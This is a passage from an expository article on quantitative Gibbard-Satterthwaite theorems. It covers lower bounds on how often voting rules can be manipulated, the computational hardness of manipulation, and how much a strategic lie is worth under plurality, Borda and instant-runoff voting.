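That example concentrates all the power in three people. The theorem guarantees only that some voter has a power of order 1/n. For no voter to have more than that, a rule would have to keep T bounded and spread it evenly. Plurality spreads power evenly, but each voter's power is about 0.08/√n, which is far more than 1/n in a large electorate. Friedgut and colleagues therefore asked, as their first open problem, whether the lower bound for the most powerful voter could be higher than 1/n.

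Mossel's 2021 survey contains an example that limits how much the lower bound can be improved. It uses the tribes function, which chooses between two alternatives by dividing the voters into many small groups. The first alternative wins if at least one group supports it unanimously, and the second wins otherwise. The groups have roughly log₂ n members, so that both results are reasonably likely. A voter is decisive only if everyone else in their group supports the first alternative and no other group supports it unanimously, which has a probability of order log n/n. With a million voters in groups of 16, a voter is decisive about once in 85,000 elections, compared with once in 1,250 under majority rule. Mossel reverses the result of the vote, so any decisive voter gains by lying. Each voter can therefore manipulate the result with a probability of order log n/n.

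The theorem needs three possible winners, and a rule with three can be built by using the tribes function twice. Half the voters use it to choose between a and b, and the other half use it to choose between the winner and c. Each alternative wins with a probability that stays well above zero as n grows, and no voter is close to being a dictator. A voter can change the outcome only by being decisive in their own half's vote, so no voter's manipulation power exceeds a constant times (log n)/n.

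So the 1/√n figure for plurality is not a lower bound for all rules, and the bound of 1/n is at most a logarithmic factor too low. There is some reason to expect that the best bound includes the logarithm. Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Nathan Linial proved in 1988 that any vote between two equally likely results gives some voter a probability of at least order (log n)/n of being decisive. But a decisive voter cannot necessarily gain by lying, so their theorem does not settle the matter.

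The two-stage tribes rule offers no real protection against manipulation, even though any given voter can rarely manipulate it. When b wins the first vote, several groups nearly always have a single member who prevented unanimous support for a. If b then loses to c, but a would have beaten c, any of those members with the ranking bac can gain by pretending to prefer a to b. The share of manipulable profiles therefore does not approach zero as the electorate grows, as it would under plurality.

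## Lower bounds for any number of alternatives

Friedgut and colleagues conjectured that their theorem also holds for m > 3 alternatives, perhaps with a lower bound that shrinks only as a power of m. Later papers extended the theorem first to particular kinds of rule and then to all rules.

### Two partial results

In *A Sufficient Condition for Voting Rules to Be Frequently Manipulable* (2008), Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer adapted the proof for three alternatives to any fixed number. As Isaksson and colleagues describe the result, a voter in a random profile who switches to a random ballot gets a preferred winner with probability at least a constant times 1/n, provided that the rule meets several conditions. The rule must be anonymous, and the winner must stay the same if every ballot is replaced by the same number of copies or if one ballot of each possible ranking is removed. Plurality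 meets these conditions, since removing one ballot of each ranking takes (m − 1)! first places from every alternative. The most restrictive condition is that certain results must not change when a small fixed fraction of the voters all cast one particular ranking. Xia and Conitzer do not calculate how the constant depends on m, so their theorem leaves open whether manipulation becomes very rare when there are many alternatives.

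In *Frequent Manipulability of Elections* (2008), Shahar Dobzinski and Ariel Procaccia allowed any number of alternatives but only two voters. They assumed the rule is Pareto optimal, meaning that it never elects an alternative when every voter prefers the same other alternative. Mossel and Rácz point out in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011) that this assumption is stronger than it looks, because an alternative that both voters rank first must win, so each of the m alternatives wins with probability at least 1/m².

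The assumption also makes it hard to apply the result to larger elections by fixing all the ballots except two. Suppose that in a plurality election, alternative a leads every other alternative by ten first places among the fixed ballots. Then a wins even if both remaining voters prefer b to a, so the resulting two-voter rule is not Pareto optimal.

### Neutral rules with four or more alternatives

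Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel proved the first lower bound that covers any number of voters and shrinks only as a power of m.

Suppose a neutral voting rule for n voters and m ≥ 4 alternatives is at distance at least ε from every rule that depends on only one voter's ballot. Then the share of manipulable profiles is at least ε²/(10⁴n³m³⁰).

The proof treats each profile as a point and joins two points if the profiles differ in only one ballot. A voting rule divides the points into m regions, one for each possible winner. A manipulable profile must be on the border of its region, because a false ballot can help a voter only if it changes the winner.

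Most profiles on a border can be safe from manipulation. Under majority rule with two alternatives, the regions share a long border, but a voter crosses it only by moving the new winner up, so no profile is manipulable. Manipulation is unavoidable near places where three regions meet. Suppose we fix all but two ballots, and the two remaining voters can together produce three different winners. If each of them can affect the result, the fixed ballots give them a two-voter rule that is not a dictatorship and has at least three possible winners. By the original Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, this rule has a manipulable profile, which differs from the starting profile in at most two ballots.

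The proof must still show that there are many such meeting places. Isaksson and colleagues adapt the canonical path method, which gives a minimum size for the border of a region. In its simplest form, the method starts with a region containing half of the N = (m!)ⁿ profiles. A path connects each profile inside the region to each profile outside it. Each path replaces the ballots one at a time, starting with voter 1. There are N²/4 such paths, and each must leave the region somewhere.

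At most nN paths can leave the region at the same point. If a path reaches a point after k steps, the first k ballots there come from its destination and the rest from its start. The path's other n ballots, k from the start and n − k from the destination, can be anything, which allows N different paths for each k. A path can leave after 0, 1, … or n − 1 steps, so the total is at most nN. The region must then have at least N²/4 ÷ nN = N/(4n) points on its border, or one profile in 4,000 with 1,000 voters.

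To find places where three regions meet, Isaksson and colleagues draw paths between two borders. Because the rule is neutral and has at least four alternatives, there are two voters, i and j, and four different alternatives, a, b, c and d, such that i can often change the winner from a to b and j can often change it from c to d. Each path starts with a pair of profiles that differ only in i's ballot and have the winners a and b, and ends with a pair that differ only in j's ballot and have the winners c and d.

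The path changes the ballots of the voters other than i and j in two rounds. In the first round, each of these voters moves to their final ballot, except that a and b keep their original order. The ballots of i and j change next. In the second round, the other voters swap a and b wherever their final ballots require it, which leaves their order of c and d unchanged.

Suppose that at some step in the first round the winner changes from a to b. The voter whose ballot changed ranks a and b in the same order on both ballots, so they can gain by switching to the new ballot if they prefer b, or back to the old one if they prefer a. If the winner changes to some third alternative, three regions meet there. The same reasoning applies to c and d in the second round. If neither round contains such a step, a pair with winners a and b must be next to a pair with winners c and d in the middle of the path,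 so four regions meet. Every path therefore leads to a manipulable profile.

At most 2n(m!)ⁿ⁺⁴ paths can lead to the same manipulable profile. Dividing the total number of paths by this figure gives a lower bound of ε²/(2n³m⁶(m!)²). Two of the three factors of n come from the minimum sizes of the two borders, and the third comes from the length of the paths.

The factorials appear because there are m! possible ballots. To remove them, Isaksson and colleagues join two profiles only if they differ by a swap of two neighbouring alternatives on one ballot. They can then apply the original theorem to a block of four neighbouring alternatives on each of two ballots. There are only 24² = 576 ways to arrange two such blocks, however many alternatives are on the ballot. This gives the bound with m³⁰, which is larger than the bound with factorials only when there are at least 20 alternatives.

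The refined proof also gives a simple way to find profitable lies. If a random voter shuffles four random neighbouring alternatives on their ballot, the voter gets a winner they prefer with probability at least ε²/(10⁹n⁴m³⁴). In the definition of manipulation power, the voter instead replaces the whole ballot at random. For that case, Isaksson and colleagues proved only a bound with a power of m! in the denominator, and they left open whether a bound without factorials holds.

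### Why neutrality matters

Requiring neutrality excludes many ordinary elections because of how they break ties. Mossel and Rácz cite a theorem from a 1983 book by the economist Hervé Moulin, which states that a rule can be both anonymous and neutral exactly when m is not a sum of divisors of n greater than 1. With 1,000 voters, such a rule exists for three alternatives but for no larger number, because 2 and 5 divide 1,000 and every whole number above 3 is a sum of 2s, 5s or both. With 1,009 voters, a prime number, such a rule exists for any m up to 1,008.

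The theorem for neutral rules therefore does not cover plurality with 1,000 voters, four alternatives and alphabetical tie-breaking. Ties are rare in large elections, but they still make up a share of profiles of order 1/√n, while the theorem guarantees a manipulable share of order only 1/n³. The manipulable profiles it guarantees could all be ones that a different tie-break would affect.

Some elections also treat alternatives differently on purpose. Mossel and Rácz give examples of candidates who were on the ballot but could not take office. In one set of local elections in Philadelphia, one judicial candidate was not a lawyer, although the post required one, another was under a court order to leave the race, and a candidate for a district seat had announced their withdrawal. In the 2010 New York State Senate elections, a dead man received 828 votes. Mossel and Rácz also mention search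 tools that combine the results of several search engines, with the engines as voters and web pages as alternatives. In child-safe mode, such a tool must not put a page with adult content first, however the engines rank the pages.

### The general theorem

Mossel and Rácz removed the neutrality condition and proved the conjecture for every number of alternatives.

Suppose a voting rule for n voters and m ≥ 3 alternatives is at distance at least ε from every strategy-proof rule. Then the share of manipulable profiles is at least ε¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷m¹⁶⁶).

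This theorem drops neutrality and also uses a more appropriate distance, the distance from the strategy-proof rules. The earlier papers used the distance from a broader class, which contains every rule that depends on only one voter's ballot and every rule with at most two possible winners. Some rules in this class are very easy to manipulate, such as the one that elects voter 1's last choice and the one that elects whichever of a and b has fewer supporters. The earlier theorems give no lower bound for these two rules, because both are in the class and so have distance zero from it. Yet both are far from the strategy-proof rules. With three alternatives, the distance is 2/3 for the rule that elects voter 1's last choice.

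The theorem's lower bound is negligible only when ε is very small, which can happen even for reasonable rules. Suppose a is the status quo and another alternative needs 60 per cent of first places to replace it. With 1,000 voters and three alternatives, the probability that a is replaced under impartial culture is less than 10⁻⁶⁵. The rule is therefore extremely close to one that always elects a, and the theorem's lower bound on the number of manipulable profiles is less than one.

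### Finding profiles on two borders at once

The proof again begins with two voters and two large borders. Without neutrality, Mossel and Rácz cannot assume that the borders involve four different alternatives. In the harder case, voter 1 can often change the winner from a to b, and voter 2 can often change it from a to c. If a profile lies on both borders, these two voters can produce three different winners, so the original theorem gives a manipulable profile at most two ballots away. But two large borders do not have to overlap, so the proof needs a way to compare them.

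Following Friedgut and colleagues, Mossel and Rácz group the profiles by how each voter orders a and b. There are 2ⁿ possible patterns, and the profiles that share a pattern form a fibre. They call a fibre large if nearly all of its profiles (all but a fraction of at most ε³/(4n³m⁹)) lie on the border where voter 1 can change the winner from a to b, and small otherwise. They group the profiles in the same way for a and c, using voter 2's border.

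Suppose first that large fibres contain a substantial part of both borders. Whether a profile is in a large fibre for a and b depends only on the voters' preferences between those two, and similarly for a and c. Each of these events has probability at least p, but they are not independent, because a voter's preference between a and b has a correlation of 1/3 with the same voter's preference between a and c. The probability that both occur could therefore be lower than p², the lower bound if they were independent. For example, a profile where 60 per cent of voters prefer a to b is less likely than average to be one where only 40 per cent prefer a to c.

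Reverse hypercontractivity, an inequality due to Christer Borell that Mossel used to prove a quantitative version of Arrow's theorem, gives a lower bound on the probability that both events occur. With a correlation of 1/3, this probability is at least p³. Here p is ε/(nm³), so at least ε³/(n³m⁹) of all profiles are in large fibres of both kinds. Nearly all profiles in a large fibre lie on the border, so at least half of this share lies on both borders. Each of these profiles leads to a manipulable one.

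Now suppose that small fibres contain much of one border, as happens under plurality with a large electorate. For any given pattern of preferences between a and b, the result still depends on where the voters rank the other alternatives. Only about 1/√n of the possible arrangements leave a and b nearly tied, so no fibre is almost entirely on the border.

A small fibre contains some profiles on voter 1's border and a substantial share that are not, so it must contain many pairs of neighbouring profiles in which one is on the border and the other is not. The two profiles in each pair differ in one ballot, but that ballot ranks a and b in the same order in both profiles because they belong to the same fibre.

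If the ballot belongs to a voter other than voter 1, the reasoning from the canonical paths applies again. If the winner has switched between a and b although no voter changed the order of those two, one of the profiles involved is manipulable. Otherwise, a third alternative wins, and the original theorem applies to voter 1 and the other voter.

If the ballot belongs to voter 1, the winner has changed from a to another alternative. If the new winner is b, voter 1 can manipulate, since both ballots have a above b. Otherwise, voter 1 can produce at least three different winners while the other ballots stay the same. If voter 1 can't manipulate in this case either, they are a temporary dictator, which means that with these other ballots they always get their favourite from a fixed set of at least three alternatives.

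A temporary dictator has no reason to lie, so the proof has to involve another voter. The rule is at distance ε from every dictatorship, so voter 1 cannot have the same menu for almost all ballots of the other voters. Changing one other ballot must therefore alter the menu or end the dictatorship in many cases. In each case, either voter 1 can manipulate after the change, or the two voters involved can produce at least three winners and each can affect the result. If the second holds, the original theorem gives a manipulable profile.

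Together, these cases give a lower bound of ε⁵/(4n⁷m¹²(m!)⁴), with the distance ε measured from the broader class.

### One voter and a menu

Mossel and Rácz remove the factorials by again swapping neighbouring alternatives, but temporary dictators make this harder. Confirming that voter 1 is choosing from a menu would require checking all m! possible ballots, and a proof of a bound without factorials can check only far fewer. They therefore work with local dictators. A voter is a local dictator over three neighbouring alternatives on their ballot if, for each of the six ways the voter can order those three, the one ranked highest wins.

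This led Mossel and Rácz to a new theorem about elections with a single voter. A strategy-proof rule for one voter always gives the voter their favourite from a fixed menu of alternatives. With three alternatives, there are 3⁶ = 729 one-voter rules but only seven possible menus. Mossel and Rácz prove that if a one-voter rule is at distance at least ε from every menu rule, the share of rankings at which the voter can gain by lying is at least ε³/(10⁵m¹⁶).

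For any one-voter rule that is not a menu rule, at least one of the m! rankings is manipulable. With ε = 0.1, the new bound improves on this minimum only when there are at least 30 alternatives. The new bound matters for the proof because m! grows faster than any fixed power of m.

Without the factorials, the bound for n voters is ε⁵/(10⁹n⁷m⁴⁶). The last step replaces the distance from the broader class with the distance from the strategy-proof rules. Mossel and Rácz prove that a rule within α of the broader class is either within 100n⁴m⁸α^(1/3) of a strategy-proof rule or manipulable at a fraction of at least α of all profiles.

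To prove this, they consider a nearby rule in the broader class. If it depends on only one voter, they use the one-voter theorem. If it has two possible winners, a and b, they first show that its outcome must depend almost entirely on which voters prefer a to b, because otherwise many profiles would be manipulable. They then use a result from property testing, the study of how to check a function by sampling its values. This result implies that if such a rule is far from every rule under which extra support never hurts, there are many cases where a loses by gaining a supporter. In each case, that supporter could have made a win by claiming to prefer b.

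### What the bounds amount to

The table gives the guaranteed share of manipulable profiles for 1,000 voters and ε = 0.1, rounded to the nearest power of ten. In the first four rows, ε is the distance from the broader class, and in the last row it is the distance from the strategy-proof rules.

| Lower bound | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 10 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaksson and colleagues (neutral rules), with factorials | – | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻⁵⁶ |
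| Isaksson and colleagues (neutral rules), without factorials | – | 10⁻³³ | 10⁻⁴⁵ | 10⁻⁵⁴ |
| Mossel and Rácz, with factorials | 10⁻³⁵ | 10⁻³⁹ | 10⁻⁶⁵ | 10⁻¹¹⁶ |
| Mossel and Rácz, without factorials | 10⁻⁵⁷ | 10⁻⁶³ | 10⁻⁸¹ | 10⁻⁹⁵ |
| Mossel and Rácz, final theorem | 10⁻³³⁴ | 10⁻³⁵⁵ | 10⁻⁴²¹ | 10⁻⁴⁷¹ |

Most of the drop in the last row comes from changing how distance is measured. To use the reduction, Mossel and Rácz must replace ε in the previous bound with ε³/(10⁶n¹²m²⁴), which is then raised to the fifth power. A rule such as plurality is also far from the broader class, so this step is unnecessary and the bounds in the third and fourth rows apply.

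Even the best of these figures is far below the true share for plurality, which is about 0.05 with 1,000 voters and three alternatives. An election of this size has about 10⁷⁷⁸ profiles, so the final theorem's share of 10⁻³³⁴ still guarantees about 10⁴⁴⁴ manipulable profiles, while the original theorem guarantees only one. With fewer than about 400 voters, however, the original theorem's guarantee of one profile is stronger.

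Mossel and Rácz say their bounds are not tight. They wanted to prove that a bound of this form exists and did not try to optimise it, and they doubt that their techniques could produce the best one. Isaksson and colleagues also suspect that their bound can be improved, as bounds proved with canonical paths often can. The bound has to shrink as n grows, because the share for plurality does. They do not know whether it has to shrink as m grows, and they suggest that for neutral rules the best bound might increase with m. Mossel's 2020 lecture notes present the proof by Mossel and Rácz and still describe it as the most general.

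For familiar rules, the direct calculations are much more informative than the general theorems. The theorems are useful because they also apply to rules nobody has examined or invented yet.

### Two meanings of "negligible"

The lower bounds are consistent with the limit theorems for plurality, Borda and other familiar rules. The limit theorems show that the share of manipulable profiles approaches zero. Isaksson and colleagues describe the chance of a successful manipulation as "non-negligible", and a chance can meet that standard while still approaching zero.

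In theoretical computer science, a probability is negligible only if, as n grows, it eventually becomes smaller than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other fixed power of 1/n. The term describes how fast a probability shrinks, so it does not apply to a single number. With a million voters, one voter can manipulate plurality at 0.15 per cent of profiles, which many people would call negligible in the everyday sense of too small to worry about.

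| Voters | 1/√n | 1/n³ | 2⁻ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³⁰ |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻³⁰¹⁰³⁰ |

Only the last column is negligible in the computer scientist's sense. Computer scientists draw the line there because an event with probability p takes about 1/p attempts to produce. If p is a fixed power of 1/n, the number of attempts grows only as a power of n, which they treat as manageable in principle, though a real manipulator may or may not be able to make that many. If p is 2⁻ⁿ, each additional voter doubles the number of attempts.

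Plurality's manipulable share, of order 1/√n, is therefore negligible for many practical purposes in a large electorate, but not in the technical sense. The general theorem implies that if a family of rules stays at a fixed distance from every strategy-proof rule, its manipulable share cannot shrink like 2⁻ⁿ. The theorem does not rule out a share that shrinks like 1/n³, which would make manipulation by a single voter practically impossible in a town of 10,000.

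Under plurality, the share of manipulable profiles shrinks as the number of voters n grows, but the number of voters who can manipulate, averaged over all profiles, grows in proportion to √n. With a million voters and three alternatives, that average is about 240.

Mossel and Rácz asked whether this average is at least of order √n for every anonymous rule. The question needs a further condition, because the rule that keeps the status quo unless every voter ranks the same other alternative first is anonymous and almost never manipulable. In *Election Manipulation*, a short review from 2012, Mossel and Rácz suggest looking for the least manipulable rule among anonymous rules that elect each alternative with probability at least 1/m². They also list as an open problem which measure of manipulability is most relevant in practice.

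## Whether manipulation is hard to find or worth the trouble

The share of manipulable profiles counts every profitable lie equally, including lies that no voter could find in time and lies that would gain a voter too little to justify the effort of working them out. If nearly all profitable lies were of these kinds, manipulation would do little harm even if the share were high.

### Computational hardness as a defence

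Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed that the difficulty of finding a successful lie could protect a voting rule. They compared voting to cryptography, where a message should be easy to read with the key and hard to read without it. To be cautious, they assumed that the manipulator already knows every other ballot, and asked how long it takes to work out which ballot to cast.

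The question is whether a manipulator who knows all the other ballots can cast one that makes a particular alternative win. Trying every possible ballot would answer it, but with 20 alternatives there are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. Computer scientists call a method efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

Under plurality, Borda, Copeland's rule and maximin, a manipulator can efficiently find a ballot that makes their preferred alternative win, if one exists. The manipulator ranks that alternative first, then fills each lower place with any remaining alternative that can go there without beating it. If none can, no ballot the manipulator casts will make the preferred alternative win.

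In the two-voter Borda election, for example, the first ballot is abcd and the second voter wants c to win. Ranking c first on the second ballot gives c a total of four points. Second place is worth two points, which would give a five points or b four, and b would beat c in the alphabetical tie-break, so d must go second. Third place is worth one point, which would give a four points and a win over c in the tie-break, so b goes third and a last. The result is cdba, the same false ballot as before.

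This method always finds a ballot that works if one exists. Under these rules, an alternative's score depends only on which alternatives the manipulator ranks below it, and ranking more below it never lowers the score. Suppose the method gets stuck even though another ballot works, and let X be the unplaced alternative that the other ballot ranks highest. That ballot ranks all the other unplaced alternatives below X, and perhaps more, yet X does not win. If the method put X in the next free place, only the other unplaced alternatives would be below it, so X would score no higher than on the other ballot, while the alternative at the top would score at least as much. The method could therefore place X, which contradicts the assumption that it was stuck. With 20 alternatives, the method needs at most 190 checks.

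Bartholdi and colleagues also found a rule for which there is no known efficient way to find a manipulation. Second-order Copeland elects the alternative with the most head-to-head wins, and breaks ties in favor of the one whose defeated opponents have the most wins in total. Chess federations used versions of it to rank players. Under this rule, the order of two alternatives far down the ballot can matter, because the result between them changes the tie-break score of every alternative that beat either one.

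Suppose there are 30 pairs of alternatives whose head-to-head contests are tied before the manipulator votes, while all other contests are settled. One ballot can decide these ties in 2³⁰ ways, more than a billion. The manipulator's favourite has several rivals with equally many wins. Each rival has beaten three of the alternatives in the tied pairs, and catches up on the tie-break only if all three win their tied contests. The manipulator must therefore make at least one of each rival's three alternatives lose. This is a version of the satisfiability problem in logic, which is NP-complete. An efficient method for any NP-complete problem would give an efficient method for all of them, and researchers widely believe that no such method exists.

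Few elections outside chess use second-order Copeland, but instant-runoff voting is also computationally hard to manipulate. According to Conitzer and Walsh's *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that a single voter's manipulation problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem) under the single transferable vote, even with only one seat to fill, when the rule is the same as instant-runoff voting. Changing the top choice on one ballot can change which candidate is eliminated first, which changes where that candidate's ballots transfer and who is eliminated next. Researchers later found similar hardness in Nanson's rule and several others. Designers can also make a rule harder to manipulate on purpose. For example, adding a preliminary round that pairs off the alternatives and keeps the majority winner of each pair often makes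 an easily manipulated rule hard to manipulate.

### Hard in the worst case

An NP-hardness proof shows only that every method will be slow on some elections, assuming that no efficient method exists for NP-complete problems, and those elections might be contrived ones that never occur. Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged this and pointed out that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem has the same weakness. They would have preferred a proof that manipulation is reliably hard, as breaking a cipher should be, but thought this was beyond the complexity theory of the time. They also accepted that a fast method that usually worked would reduce the practical value of their idea.

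These hardness results also require the number of alternatives to grow without limit. With five alternatives there are only 120 possible ballots, and a computer can try them all under any rule whose winner is easy to calculate. For instant-runoff voting, Conitzer found a much faster method that takes about n × 1.62ᵐ steps for n voters and m alternatives. The factor 1.62ᵐ is about 125 for ten alternatives and 15,500 for 20, so the computation is still easy in both cases.

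With 128 alternatives, the factor exceeds 10²⁶ in the worst case, but searches are usually much shorter. Walsh (2009), in *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote*, improved the method and tested it on millions of simulated instant-runoff elections with up to 128 alternatives and about as many voters. In each election, one voter tried to make a randomly chosen alternative win. Within a few minutes, and usually within seconds, the program always either found a ballot that worked or proved that none existed. Under impartial culture, the amount of searching grew roughly like 1.008ᵐ, and it grew even more slowly when the ballots resembled one another. The longest searches came in elections with many voters and many alternatives, where one voter could hardly ever change the result.

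In *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, Walsh constructed hard cases for groups of manipulators with unequal voting weights under antiplurality by making all the other voters agree and balancing the two sides exactly. Adding one voter who chose at random, with a weight similar to the manipulators' weights, made the problem easy again.

### Shuffling four alternatives

Experiments can cover only the rules and distributions that somebody has thought to try. The general lower bounds apply to all rules that are far from strategy-proof, including rules designed to be hard to manipulate. They also come with a way of looking for lies that requires no understanding of the rule:

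1. Draw a profile under impartial culture and pick one of the n voters at random.
2. Pick one of the m − 3 blocks of four neighbouring alternatives on that voter's ballot.
3. Put those four alternatives in a random order and leave the rest of the ballot alone.

The new ballot gets the voter a preferred winner with at least inverse-polynomial probability, as Isaksson and colleagues showed for neutral rules and Mossel and Rácz for all others. (Their statement lets the block start at any position up to n − 3, which is a misprint for m − 3.)

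Mossel and Rácz's theorem guarantees an inverse-polynomial share of profiles at which some voter can gain by reordering one block of four adjacent alternatives. The procedure picks that voter with probability 1/n, the right block with probability 1/(m − 3) and a successful order with probability at least 1/24. The product of the share and these three probabilities is still inverse-polynomial, and a random lie succeeds at least that often.

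The two-voter Borda election has four alternatives, so the only block is the whole ballot. The first voter already gets their favourite, and only one of the second voter's 24 possible orders, cdba, makes c win. The procedure therefore succeeds at this profile with probability 1/2 × 1/24 = 1/48.

A voter can try every shuffle instead of picking one at random. With m alternatives, there are at most 24(m − 3) ballots to check, or 408 when m is 20, and the voter only needs to be able to work out who would win with each. At the profiles counted in the theorem, someone can therefore quickly find a lie that gets them a better result, even if the rule is hard to manipulate in the worst case. Isaksson and colleagues conclude that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely".

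The theorem for three alternatives could not support this conclusion, because a voter then has only five possible lies and can try them all, so finding one that works is not hard. The computational question arises only when the number of alternatives, m, can grow, so it matters that the later bounds shrink as a power of m rather than as 1/m!.

The practical threat is much weaker than the word "efficient" suggests. For a neutral rule with 1,000 voters, ten alternatives and ε = 0.1, Isaksson and colleagues guarantee a success rate of only 10⁻⁵⁷. Repeating the procedure means drawing a new profile each time, but a real voter faces one set of ballots, and if nobody can manipulate at that profile, no number of shuffles will help. The theorems therefore disprove the claim that nearly all manipulations can be hard to find, in the technical sense of "nearly all", but they do not show that a typical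 voter can find a lie that helps.

### What the bounds leave open

Friedgut and colleagues gave three reasons why computational hardness might still be useful. One was that the existing bound covered only neutral rules, but Mossel and Rácz later proved a bound without that restriction.

Another objection, which still stands, is that the theorems assume uniformly random votes, and real votes may be far from uniform. Walsh's results for correlated ballots suggest that under some other distributions, instant-runoff voting is also easy to manipulate when manipulation is possible at all. But they concern one rule, and no general theorem excludes a combination of rule and distribution that makes successful manipulations hard to find.

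Friedgut and colleagues also pointed out that a random voter's chance of success is an average, so it could come entirely from a few voters while most could not manipulate efficiently or at all. This happens under some rules, such as the one that picks the plurality winner using only the ballots of three fixed voters.

Under an anonymous rule, however, all voters have the same chance of manipulating successfully before the profile is known, because the rule and impartial culture both treat them alike. In a given election, though, only one person may have the opportunity. For example, if changing the status quo requires unanimity and all voters but one support the same change, only the remaining voter can alter the result by lying. Under plurality, about a sixth of a large electorate can manipulate when the two leaders tie. The objection therefore has little force against plurality, but it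 still limits what the general theorems show.

### When a small cost is enough

Even a lie that is easy to find takes some effort, and a voter in a large electorate has little chance of benefiting from it. Baharad and Neeman argue that this is enough to keep voters honest under scoring rules.

For example, under plurality with three alternatives and impartial culture, a given voter among n can manipulate with probability about 0.24/√n. Let G be the value to this voter of getting their second choice instead of their last, and let k be the effort of working out how to vote, measured on the same scale. Even if the voter then always recognises an opportunity, the effort is worthwhile only if 0.24G/√n is greater than k. If k is one per cent of G, it is not worthwhile with more than about 600 voters. If G is worth 100 dollars, the expected gain is 24 cents with 10,000 voters and 2.4 cents with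 a million.

A voter who knows nothing about the other ballots has no reason to lie, even if lying takes no effort. Suppose someone with the ranking cba puts b first. This helps if a and b tie for the lead, because b then wins instead of a. It hurts if c would have beaten a by one vote, or b by one or two. Under impartial culture, these four close results are about equally likely, so the lie hurts three times as often as it helps. The trouble of manipulating therefore lies mostly in finding out how other people will vote. Baharad and Neeman also note that uncertainty about other voters lowers the chance of success below their bound.

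That information is often easy to get, which is the main weakness of the argument. If polls show a and b level and c far behind, c's supporters can see without calculating that they should choose between a and b. Their votes are still unlikely to decide the election, but voting for c is just as unlikely to do any good. Manipulation may take almost no effort in such an election, even if the effort it takes under impartial culture would deter a voter.

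The economist Gabriel Carroll addressed this problem in *A Quantitative Approach to Incentives* (2011) by looking for the beliefs that make lying most attractive. He defines a rule's susceptibility as the largest expected gain any voter could get from misreporting. The voter's utilities are between 0 and 1, and the voter may hold any belief under which the other ballots are independent draws from the same distribution. If lying is more trouble than this gain is worth, no voter with such beliefs should lie.

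Under plurality, consider a supporter of c who likes b almost as much, assigns a utility of 0 to a, and expects each other voter to choose between a and b by a fair coin toss. One ballot decides between a and b with probability about √(2/(πn)), or 0.80/√n, so the susceptibility is at least about that much. This is more than three times the figure under impartial culture, but with a million voters it is still only 0.0008. The argument that a little trouble would deter manipulation under plurality therefore does not depend on every ranking being equally likely. Carroll found that several rules thought to resist manipulation, including instant-runoff voting, were more susceptible than plurality by this measure.

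Whether manipulation is worth the effort also depends on what the voter cares about. If G includes benefits to the whole population, it may grow in proportion to n, and then the expected gain grows like √n instead of shrinking. Voting honestly also takes effort and rarely changes the result, yet millions of people do it, so weighing effort against private benefit cannot fully explain what voters do.

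In committees, the chance of success is not small. Baharad and Neeman calculate how often two given alternatives are close enough under Borda for one more voter to manipulate the result between them. With three alternatives, the figure is 22.5 per cent when there are six other voters and 7.9 per cent when there are 50. A 7.9 per cent chance could easily justify a few minutes' thought, though Baharad and Neeman consider manipulation a second-order concern even in fairly small groups. A political party can also work out the best false ballot once and pass it to its supporters. Berker and colleagues mention Australian parties that issued such tactical voting instructions and lost support among their own voters as a result.

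### How many honest votes a lie is worth

Instead of lying, a voter could, for example, drive like-minded neighbours to the polls. Berker and colleagues measure the value of a lie against this alternative. Their measure, manipulation leverage, is the number of extra honest ballots that a voter needs in the worst case to do as well as with the best lie. The definition also requires that any larger number be enough.

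One of their examples has four candidates. With 13 voters, the rankings are:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 (the manipulator) | abcd |
| 1 | dabc |
| 3 | bcda |
| 3 | cdab |
| 5 | dcba |

Suppose all ties go against the manipulator. If everyone is honest, the manipulator's last choice, d, wins under both Borda and instant-runoff voting. If the manipulator reports cabd, c wins under both. The Borda scores are as follows.

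| Candidate | Honest ballots | Manipulator reports cabd | One extra abcd ballot | Two extra abcd ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 7 | 11 | 14 |
| b | 17 | 16 | 19 | 21 |
| c | 26 | 28 | 27 | 28 |
| d | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| **Winner** | **d** | **c** | **d** | **c** |

The lie is worth two honest votes under Borda and 12 under instant-runoff voting, where it saves c from early elimination. With honest ballots, a goes out first and c second, and c's three supporters then move to d. With the false ballot, c has four first places to b's three, so b goes out instead of c. b's supporters then move to c, who beats d 7–6.

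Extra abcd ballots do not help c avoid elimination. They add first-place votes for a, but b and c still have three each, and if c loses that tie, d gains c's supporters and later b's. The final is then between a and d, and all 12 of the other voters prefer d. For a to win, the manipulator needs 12 extra ballots, which give a majority of 13 to 12.

Borda's leverage is m − 2. Suppose a voter who prefers x to y makes x overtake y by lying. The honest ballot already gives x at least one point more than y, and no ballot can give x more than m − 1 points more, so the lie gains x at most m − 2 points on y. Each extra honest ballot gains x at least one point on y, so m − 2 of them do as much as the lie. As these ballots are added, only candidates the voter prefers to y can overtake y. If one of them wins before x catches up, it is because the voter ranks it even higher than x.

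Under plurality, extra honest ballots go to the voter's favourite, which may have no chance of winning. Suppose 50 voters put b first, 50 put c first, and one ranks a first, b second and c third. If c wins ties, this last voter can elect b by putting b first. To do as well honestly, the voter needs 50 extra ballots, enough for a to beat both b and c. This is the worst case for 101 voters.

Under instant-runoff voting, extra honest ballots can backfire. In another example with 27 voters and five candidates, adding three copies of one voter's ballot elects that voter's second choice, adding ten elects the last choice, and adding 20 elects the first. Antiplurality has no finite leverage. If every voter has the ranking abc and ties go to b, then a and b tie and b wins no matter how many abc ballots are added, but one voter can elect a by putting b last.

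No anonymous, onto rule can guarantee leverage below m − 2 for electorates of every size. With three alternatives, this means only that no such rule is strategy-proof for every number of voters, which the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem already shows, but with more alternatives the result is stronger. In a small electorate, another rule can still have lower leverage than Borda. With five voters and ten alternatives, leverage is eight under Borda and two under plurality.

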